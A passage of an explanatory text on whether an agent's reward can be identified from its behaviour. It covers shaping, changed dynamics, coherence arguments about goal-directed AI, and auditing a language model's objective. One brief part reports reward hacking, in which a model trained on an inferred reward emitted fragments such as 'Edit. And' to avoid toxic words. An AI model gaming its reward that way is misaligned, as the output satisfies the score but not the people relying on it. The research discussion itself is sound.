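| Choices between lotteries over complete courses | Positive scaling and the same two changes | The gaps between total returns, in unknown units |

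S'-redistribution doesn't affect a policy, which depends only on average rewards, but it can affect comparisons between finished trips, because the person comparing them sees which outcome occurred.

Different kinds of data can therefore complement each other. The exact value of each action rules out potential shaping but allows S'-redistribution. Adding the exact return of each complete course rules out S'-redistribution on reachable steps. The returns alone would still allow some potential shaping.

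The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Every kind of data in the table except noiseless comparisons is enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and Abate point out that with a noisily rational policy, all the remaining candidate reward functions rank policies in the same order.

### Why mistakes are informative

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. The reason is that, under the usual model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If a judge prefers one course of action to another with probability P, and their returns are G₁ and G₂, the model implies

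G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log[P / (1 − P)].

With β = 1, a judge who prefers the courier's workshop route 69% of the time must value it 0.8 more than direct delivery. If the payment for direct delivery rises to 10.7, the judge prefers the workshop route 52% of the time, which reveals that the difference in value is now 0.1. A judge who never makes mistakes picks the workshop route every time in both cases, so those choices don't reveal the size of the difference.

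Comparing partial courses reveals even more, because one of them can be empty. An empty course has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step gives that step's reward directly.

This depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a judge picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap is. The formula then puts every gap at log 9 ≈ 2.2. If trip a beats trip b by 2.2 and b beats c by 2.2, then a should beat c by 4.4, but the formula again gives 2.2. No reward function fits all these answers, so the algorithm can only return a compromise, from which we can learn little about how much better one trip is than another.

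Getting only β wrong is much less serious, since it multiplies all the inferred gaps by the same factor. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observed policies. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice recovers the right ranking of policies if the only mistake is in β, and is not guaranteed to recover it after any other mistake about how the agent chooses. The best policy is easier to recover. For that, it's enough that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. (An observer who has no idea how the agent plans faces a harder problem, covered in "Whether every behaviour fits some objective".)

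The results also assume unlimited data. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, the judge makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred comparisons will almost certainly contain no mistakes, in which case they show that the gap is large but not how large.

### When the odds change

The guarantees so far cover only the environment in which the observer collected the data. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 in either state, and another gives 8 in the first and 0 in the second. Both average 4, so they differ only by S'-redistribution, and the observer cannot tell them apart from any policy in this environment. If the odds change to 9 to 1 in favour of the first state, the first function still averages 4 but the second averages 7.2.

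| Payments in the two next states | Average at even odds | Average at 9 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 and 0 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 124 and −116 | 4 | 100 |
| −126 and 134 | 4 | −100 |

If another action gives a reward of 5 and nothing else differs, the agent rejects the uncertain action in training under all four reward functions. After the change, it accepts that action under the middle two.

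The last two rows illustrate a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which holds for any true reward function, any two sets of transition dynamics, and any target number for each action in each state. Some reward function gives every action the same average reward as the true one under the old dynamics, but gives the target under the new dynamics wherever the probabilities have changed. For each action whose probabilities have changed, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution, because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

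Even unlimited observation of a policy in training therefore does not constrain the average reward of any action whose outcome probabilities later change. Skalse and Abate show that this holds however small the change is. If the dynamics differ at all, then whatever the true reward function is, the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment can be as high as 1, the maximum. At a distance of 1, the two reward functions rank policies in opposite ways.

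That result is less alarming than it sounds when the change is small, because STARC ignores the overall size of the rewards. If the odds move from 50–50 to 51–49, an average of 100 requires payments of 4,804 and −4,796. Someone who knows that all payments lie between 0 and 8 can be sure that the new average is between 3.92 and 4.08. If the odds move to 9 to 1, the same limits only place the average between 0.8 and 7.2. So a limit on the size of rewards gives real protection against small changes in the dynamics but little against large ones. The limit has to come from outside knowledge, because the behaviour is consistent with rewards of any size.

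The data give no information about the reward for states that the agent could never reach in training. The robot had this problem with lava, because its training world contained none and the data were therefore compatible with every possible penalty for driving through it.

### When the discount changes

The formula for potential shaping includes the discount factor, so shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another. Suppose an observer watches the courier at γ = 0.9 and infers the shaped rewards from earlier, with Φ(workshop) = 5. These rewards, 4.5 for going to the workshop and 7 for delivering from there, fit the courier's behaviour as well as the original rewards of 0 and 12 do.

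Now suppose someone uses the inferred rewards where γ is 0.8. Under the original rewards, the workshop route is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so delivering at once for 10 is better. Under the inferred rewards, the workshop route is worth 4.5 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.1, so the robot goes to the workshop. The shaping adds 0.9 × 5 at the first step, but with the new discount factor it subtracts only 0.8 × 5 at the second. Any potential above 4 at the workshop would produce the same error.

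Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch between discount factors is unsafe, however small, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next. As with the dynamics, the distance between candidate reward functions can reach its maximum, but small changes in the discount factor γ cause serious errors only if the potentials are large.

A wrong assumption about the agent's discount factor causes a related error. Suppose the courier's discount factor is 0.8, but the observer assumes it is 0.9. The observer knows that direct delivery pays 10 and that the trip to the workshop pays nothing, and infers from the courier's noisy choices that the workshop route is worth 9.6. At 0.9, that implies a workshop payment of 9.6 / 0.9 ≈ 10.67 instead of the actual 12. The observer has mistaken impatience for low pay, and will wrongly predict that a courier with γ = 0.9 delivers directly.

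### Rewards that depend only on states and actions

The theorem about changed odds depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Many researchers use the less flexible form R(s, a), which doesn't depend on the next state. S'-redistribution is then impossible, because there is only one reward for each state and action.

The objection is right about that theorem, but it doesn't rule out potential shaping. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, any potential shaping can be written as a function of state and action. The shaped rewards for the courier and the rewards in the discount example both have this form, so the objection doesn't apply to the discount example.

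Inferred rewards can also fail when only the dynamics change. Suppose the road becomes unreliable, so some attempts to reach the workshop leave the robot at the depot. Shaping that depends on the next state would give nothing for a failed attempt, since the robot hasn't moved and the depot's potential is 0. But a reward of the form R(s, a) gives 4.5 whether or not the attempt succeeds. If fewer than about 44% of attempts fail, the original and inferred rewards have the same best policy. Above that, a robot with the original rewards delivers at once, while a robot with the inferred rewards never delivers from either place and keeps trying to reach the workshop for the 4.5.

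The restriction is also an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it may be false. If the true payments are 8 and 0, and equally likely in training, an observer who allows only one number per action will record 4. That number fits the training data perfectly but is wrong by 3.2 when the odds become 9 to 1. Adding a state for each outcome converts rewards for outcomes into rewards for states, but the observer then needs data about the added states.

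Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of inferring the dynamics from the optimal actions for every reward function of a given form. Rewards that depend on the next state are more flexible, which makes them hard to infer but useful for identifying the dynamics. The optimal actions for these rewards identify almost all dynamics exactly, provided every transition has a positive probability and the agent has a choice of action in at least one state. With rewards of the form R(s, a), a family of different dynamics shares the same optimal actions.

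### Watching an agent in several environments

An observer can narrow down the candidate reward functions by watching the same agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which is on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent chooses y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how its reward compares with x's.

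An observer who can build any environment needs very few of them to infer the reward function. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent acts optimally. Their method first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the agent can stay in one state or move to another. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and gambling between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The environments implement von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility.

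One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 1% of the reward range, about 21 environments are enough. The recovered reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which no experiment of this kind could determine.

Most observers have to choose from a limited set of environments, and Amin and Singh propose that they pick whichever one is guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. They prove that this greedy rule nearly matches the best possible guarantee but needs a logarithmic factor more environments. They also tested how accurately rewards can be inferred from a single maze. On a 10-by-10 grid with a top reward of 10, they tried 100 random mazes and ten settings of a standard method. Even the best combination got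 at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough if the agent is noisily rational. They assume rewards of the form R(s, a) and an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus of known weight λ for keeping its choices random. From one environment, the observer learns that

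R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)],

where π is the observed policy and v can be any function of states. For the courier, this leaves two numbers open, the potentials of the depot and the workshop.

A second environment helps if its potential shaping is different. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition of Cao and colleagues in these terms. The observer can't identify the reward if some potential Φ in the first environment and some potential Ψ in the second change the rewards in the same way:

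γ₁E₁[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(S′)] − Ψ(s) for every state and action.

Constant potentials always satisfy this equation in tasks that never end. If every solution has at least one constant potential, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

Observing the courier at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.8 is enough to determine all four rewards exactly, provided the observer knows both discount factors. The potential is 0 once a delivery ends the task, so the rewards for the two deliveries require Φ and Ψ to be equal at both places. The reward for going to the workshop then requires 0.9 × Φ(workshop) = 0.8 × Φ(workshop), so Φ(workshop) = 0. The reward for turning back likewise gives Φ(depot) = 0.

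Making the road unreliable is less informative. If some attempts to reach the workshop fail and nothing else changes, equal potentials at the depot and the workshop alter the rewards in the same way in both environments. The observer therefore can't determine one number, however long they watch. To settle it, the second environment would have to differ in a way that makes those potentials alter the rewards differently.

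It also has to differ enough. In the discount example, the observer finds Φ(workshop) by dividing a measured difference by 0.9 − 0.8, so a measurement error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.1. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it becomes an error of 1. More generally, Cao and colleagues say that how well the method works with real data depends on how sensitive the system of equations is to small errors.

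Two environments are no longer enough in general if rewards can depend on the next state. If an action has two possible next states, and its average reward is 4 when they are equally likely and 7.2 when the first has a 90% chance, then the rewards are 8 for reaching the first and 0 for the second. With ten possible next states, one needs at least ten environments with suitably different odds, even before accounting for potential shaping.

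These experiments are less artificial than they sound. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the observer could watch one agent adapting to an environment that changes over time. But it acknowledges that real people don't follow the idealised model of noisy choice.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the whole reward

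An observer may be able to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that data from environments with linearly independent transition matrices (the tables of next-state probabilities) can guarantee that this is possible.

Sometimes such transfer works in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. The worlds differ only in which comparisons their walls and paths allow the agent to make.

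With only one environment, the observer has to add an assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which selects one candidate reward function. It then estimates the reward and the solution for the new environment together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the original data than estimating them in sequence. But the observer can't tell from the data whether the chosen averages are right. If an observer of the courier correctly sets direct delivery to 10 but sets turning back to −5 instead of 0, the result is the same shaped rewards that failed on the unreliable road.

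More demonstrations from the same environment don't solve this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure weights errors in the reward by how much they affect the agent's behaviour. Errors that have no effect, such as potential shaping, get zero weight, so they can be any size no matter how many demonstrations there are.

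In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the same measure to choose which environment to observe the agent in next. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

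They also prove that the return lost in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and that the observer knows how noisy the agent's choices are. Assuming the wrong noise level adds an error that depends on how far the agent is from optimal under the assumed level.

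The guarantee for environments outside the available set includes an extra error that remains however many demonstrations are given. An observer who has watched the courier only on the normal road and the unreliable one faces this error, because the number they could not determine from those two roads could matter in another environment.

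## Whether every behaviour fits some objective

The methods for inferring a reward all assume something about how the agent chooses and what kind of reward it has. Without such assumptions, any behaviour fits some objective. For example, a courier might circle forever between the depot and the workshop. If each move gives a reward of 1 and each delivery gives 0, circling has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and is the best policy.

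### Shah's argument

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a construction of this kind against a popular argument about advanced AI. It starts from the claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a *dominated* strategy, one that never does better than some available alternative and is certain to do worse in some situation. On this argument, people couldn't spot such failures in an agent much smarter than themselves, because the agent would have spotted them first. They should therefore expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

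Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) replies in roughly these steps:

1. Take any policy that picks an action after every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less.
2. Every policy therefore maximises expected utility for some utility function.
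3. Some policies aren't directed at any goal. Examples are a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".
4. So the fact that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed.
5. The feared behaviour, such as gathering resources, comes from pursuing goals. Coherence alone therefore gives no reason to expect it.

The first step needs a small change for tasks that can end. Suppose a courier delivers at once from the depot but would turn back if it were at the workshop. Under U, delivering at once earns 1. Going to the workshop, turning back and then delivering earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the courier's policy isn't optimal. Giving a reward of 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others solves the problem, because no course of action can then total more than 0 and only the courier's policy reaches 0.

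The third step relies on intuition, since Shah doesn't define "goal-directed" formally. Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could predict the world accurately without using its predictions. The theorems don't rule out such a robot, though nobody would build one. Shah also expects that an agent with an explicitly written utility function will usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

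Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still constrains preferences, but most of its axioms concern lotteries. If every action has a known result and the outcomes are whole histories of the universe, the axioms require only a consistent ranking of those histories. An observer can always supply one by ranking the history that the agent chose above the others. The theorem can rule out more behaviour when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on snapshots.

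### Valuing only the final state

John Wentworth and David Lorell show how much changes if only the end result counts. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, each action has one known result, and only the final state has any value. The value of being in state S at time t is then the best final value the agent can still reach:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ reachable from S in one step.

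A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest V.

Suppose an agent can move freely among three rooms, and its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in the first room is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other two. The same holds for the second and third rooms, so all three must have equal value. The policy therefore fits only an objective that is indifferent between the rooms, and every policy is optimal under that objective.

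The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that at some time the policy moves to A from one state and to B from another, although both A and B were reachable from each. Then A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, so they are equally good. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must also be equally good. A cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, forces equality too. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy fits only an objective that values them all equally. Otherwise, one can group the states that must be equal, rank the groups by the policy's choices and use the ranks as values. If the policy is only approximately optimal, the values that had to be equal only have to be close.

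The theorem depends on giving no reward for earlier steps. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if such rewards were allowed, an objective could reward each action a policy takes, and every policy would again be optimal for some non-trivial objective.

Recording the agent's history in the final state has the same effect. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gave the example of a building with two doors and two prize rooms, where the agent can reach either room from either door. The agent always goes straight ahead, which takes it to room A from the front door and room B from the side door. If room A is worth 5 and room B is worth 4, the agent would score higher from the side door by going to room A instead. If the objective also adds 3 for having gone straight, going straight scores highest from both doors.

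| Entrance | A, room only | B, room only | A, with bonus | B, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front door | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Side door | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

If only the room counts, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. With the bonus, it is optimal even though the rooms differ in value. Another reader noted that the theorem also rules nothing out if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet, because each final state then identifies the path to it. In practice, many different paths lead to indistinguishable states, so the theorem usually rules out some behaviour.

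The proof also works only if the agent can see the whole current state. More importantly for Shah's argument, the theorem doesn't show that an agent cares about final states. Wentworth claims in the comments that if an agent makes and carries out long-term plans, it must approximately maximise some utility function over distant states. The twitching robot makes no such plans, so his claim is compatible with Shah's argument.

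### What the agent would have chosen

A single run shows only that the agent chose one history over the rest. Its choices in other situations reveal more. Suppose an agent takes tea when offered tea or coffee, coffee when offered coffee or juice, and juice when offered juice or tea. If it strictly prefers what it takes, no utility function over the three drinks fits its choices. Developers can run this sort of test on an AI system by giving it many inputs. Shah has accepted that expected utility maximisation is not an empty description when someone specifies how the agent would behave in all these other situations.

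But the agent's choices can still fit an objective if "tea when coffee was available" and "tea when juice was available" count as different outcomes, because each choice can then be the best one. The test therefore works only if someone first decides which outcomes count as the same, just as the toy theorem holds only if someone decides that the route to a room doesn't matter.

### Whether incoherent agents must lose out

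The popular argument also starts from a disputed premise. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the general idea that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit a consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste money on taxis.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The results people usually cite for this claim establish other things.

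| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Jeffrey–Bolker | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss | Any condition on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
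| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap in their preferences, and no expected utility function represents them.

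Such a gap seems to make the person exploitable. They might swap the egg for the album, then pay a dollar to swap back, which leaves them a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. A person who follows this rule refuses the second swap and so avoids the loss without acting against any of their preferences, which are still incomplete.

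Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has defended each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with arguments of this kind, objects that the rule makes choices depend on past options. He argues that once the egg is gone, the fact that it was available earlier is no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley replies that this objection concerns what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI concerns what advanced agents will do. An agent with a good memory might well follow the rule.

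Other critics think the dispute is partly verbal. Shah constructed a simple theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. It shows that if no cycle of switches can drain the agent's money, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that having no cycles is a much weaker property than maximising expected utility. Thornley also concedes that an agent following the rule behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete, but only after it has turned down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time.

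Thornley describes an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility, while Shah argues that every agent can. These claims are compatible because Thornley's is about preferences over eggs and albums, whereas Shah's construction takes only behaviour as given and allows utility to depend on whole histories.

### Pressure towards goals

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Grace gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes.

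Some utility function ranks this sequence of purchases first. But if the assistant's internal mechanisms favour both better memberships and saving money, and weigh them inconsistently from one purchase to the next, then the assistant has a reason to change by its own standards, and its makers have a reason to change it. Competition with more consistent assistants may add to the pressure to change.

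Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases. It will also waste less and so pursue its existing aims more effectively.

This answers a different question from Shah's, as Grace recognises. It also assumes that the agent starts with something like preferences about ordinary things such as money. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, where many violate the independence axiom when choosing between gambles. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the pressure changes an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency and alter its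 preferences, the likely losses are large enough to matter, and the agent responds to them by becoming more coherent. It could instead conclude that losing money is good, because each exchange seemed good.

Training can provide a more direct reason to expect an agent to have goals. If developers score an agent on its results, training will tend to remove behaviour that wastes effort by going in circles. The case for goal-directedness then depends on what the developers reward, and coherence theorems add little to it.

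### Preferring simpler descriptions

One could also reject Shah's utility function for being needlessly complicated, and call an agent goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by giving it a goal. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world, works out the effects of every movement and picks the twitch because a utility function rewards it. For a chess program, assuming that it tries to win may give the shorter program.

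The proposal separates the robot from the chess program, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length, which can be very large. A more practical version is based on which description a particular observer finds most useful. But someone who knows nothing about computers may best predict what a laptop will do by imagining that it wants things, and that is not evidence that the laptop will seek power.

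Simplicity helps even less when the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its objective into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Behaviour constrains only the combination of p and R, much as choices under uncertainty constrain only the combination of beliefs and values.

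The next table gives five pairs that each explain why a courier goes to the workshop and delivers there. The middle three are Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate* pairs.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises return | 10 at the depot, 12 at the workshop | It wants payment and plans well |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action it takes, 0 for others | It wants to do exactly what it does |
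| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action it takes, 0 for others | It dislikes everything it does |
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Minimises return | −10 at the depot, −12 at the workshop | It hates payment and always fails to avoid it |

The second pair is essentially Shah's construction. Its planner ignores the reward, so it would produce the same behaviour with any reward function, and behaviour alone therefore can't exclude any of them. Watching the courier in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can ignore the reward in those too. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does to help, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

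They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a pair explains the policy, applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. This assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which such basic operations are short.

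Similar reasoning applies to the last row. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner undo the reversal takes only a few instructions, so a person's true reward function and its opposite give explanations of about the same length. The standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. Ten extra bits would therefore make one explanation about 1,000 times less likely than the other, but which one is longer may depend on the language they are written in.

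Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation has to treat this as a bias and state its size, while the pair that rewards every observed action treats the behaviour as perfect.

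This conjecture is unproven. The reasonable explanation may also be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, which would make the degenerate pairs slightly longer. The informal argument for the conjecture may also apply too broadly. One could build degenerate laws of physics that simply list everything that happens, and the true laws are complex too, yet many people trust simplicity to find them. Neither objection removes the problem of the reversed reward, because the explanation that uses it is about as short as the true one.

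*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for anyone who only wants predictions. Someone who only wants to predict the courier can use any row of the table, but someone who wants to help it has to know whether it wants payment or hates being paid. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that the purpose of attributing preferences in this way is to satisfy them, not to improve predictions.

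### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what the agent could want or what counts as a mistake, which no observation of its behaviour can establish. Assuming that people are noisily rational excludes all the minimising planners, but leads the observer to mistake systematic biases for preferences. A weaker assumption is that people are close to noisily rational, with a planner that can adapt to fit their errors. Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known and then use it to infer rewards in other tasks, which assumes that people plan the same way in both. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study in which learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps led to significant practical difficulties.

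Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some normative assumptions, because people often agree about one another's desires and mistakes. But the agreement is imperfect, because in experiments the two authors cite, people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The limits on an objective and the choice of planner together determine what specifying that objective implies. The table shows this for the courier that circles forever.

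| Objectives allowed | Planner | Which objectives fit circling forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reward for each step | Exact maximiser | Some, as for any other policy |
| Positive payments for deliveries, nothing for moves | Exact maximiser | None |
| Positive payments for deliveries, nothing for moves | Exact minimiser | All |

In the first row, "the courier maximises its reward" predicts nothing until someone states the reward. In the second, the same statement predicts that the courier will eventually deliver whatever the payments are, though changing them can affect where it delivers. In the third, the courier circles whatever the payments are, so changing them within the allowed range does not affect its behaviour.

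## Inferring a trained model's objective

Training may not produce a model that pursues the reward its developers wrote, so anyone who wants to know what a finished language model pursues has to infer it from the model. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that the model's reward may be only partially identifiable from its outputs.

Suppose an auditor compares a model's text before and after training meant to make it less toxic. In every pair, the trained model's text is one unit more harmless and one unit more polite. If the reward is a × harmlessness + b × politeness, the auditor can learn something about a + b from these pairs, but not how the sum is divided between a and b.

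| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on politeness | Reward gap in every pair | Reward for a polite insult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A method that returns a single best-fitting reward, and breaks ties by preferring small weights, gives the middle row. The auditor cannot tell from this result alone that the other two rows also fit, or that the three rows score polite insults differently.

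### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their method has five steps:

1. For each prompt, sample one continuation from a baseline model and one from a version trained to pursue some objective.
2. Convert each continuation o into a list of features φ(o), by averaging the language model's internal representations of the text.
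3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(o), and start with a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight.
4. Assume that the trained model's continuation o⁺ is preferred to the baseline's o⁻ with the Bradley–Terry probability, after multiplying the reward gap θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)] by a fixed number α.
5. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that make the observed pairs likely. The exact answer is too hard to compute, so approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

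The fourth step may look arbitrary, since nobody has compared the texts. But suppose training reached the penalised optimum from earlier, π(o) = π_ref(o) exp(R(o)/β)/Z. Given two continuations, one from each model, the probability that o is the trained model's and o′ the baseline's is then

π(o)π_ref(o′) / [π(o)π_ref(o′) + π(o′)π_ref(o)] = 1/(1 + exp(−[R(o) − R(o′)]/β)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/β. In effect, the method learns to tell the two models apart and infers the reward from their differences.

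Bou and colleagues tested it on seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to continue prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset without toxicity, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. The average inferred reward picked out the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

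To narrow the set of candidate rewards, they split the pairs into five rounds and started each round from the distribution the previous one had produced. They measured the distribution's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the distribution's volume shrinks. For the smaller Llama, the log-determinant was −196 after single-round fitting and −897 after five sequential rounds.

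That difference corresponds to a volume about 10¹⁵² times smaller, although the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller. The change in volume is so large because this Llama's representations have 2,048 features, and small changes in each direction multiply. Accuracy on pairs was slightly lower, at 75.2% instead of 76.0%.

Splitting the evidence into rounds does not remove ambiguity by itself. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in five batches or one, so any reduction in ambiguity must come from extra data or from the approximation.

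The approximation can also make the rewards look better determined than they are. In the example with harmlessness and politeness, the pairs give no information about the difference between the two weights. Giving each weight an independent distribution makes both weights, and therefore their difference, look more certain.

### Flagging inputs and training on the result

An auditor also needs to know where the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues measured this using the variance of a text's reward across the distribution of candidate rewards, which is large when the candidates disagree about that text. To test the measure, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting texts. The variance ranked an affected text above an unaffected one 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–70% for the average inferred reward and 55–58%, little better than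 chance, for a toxicity classifier.

The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Some correlation is expected, whatever information the pairs contain about the reward. The variance of a weighted sum with independent weights is Σσᵢ²φᵢ(o)², and the features are scaled to put the average training text at zero, so the variance tends to grow with distance from that average.

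So the method can flag unusual text, but low variance doesn't show that the candidates agree. For example, a harmless, polite text has features (1, 1) and a polite insult has (−1, 1). The formula gives both the same variance, although the evidence is only about the first.

In a final test, the baseline model was trained with the average inferred reward. The reward from the first round led to *reward hacking*: the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

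Training a model on the inferred reward is a harder test than predicting pairs, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward scores highly, including kinds of text that no pair contained. But Bou and colleagues could compare the results with those from training on the true reward, which someone auditing a model with an unknown objective cannot do.

### What more pairs cannot settle

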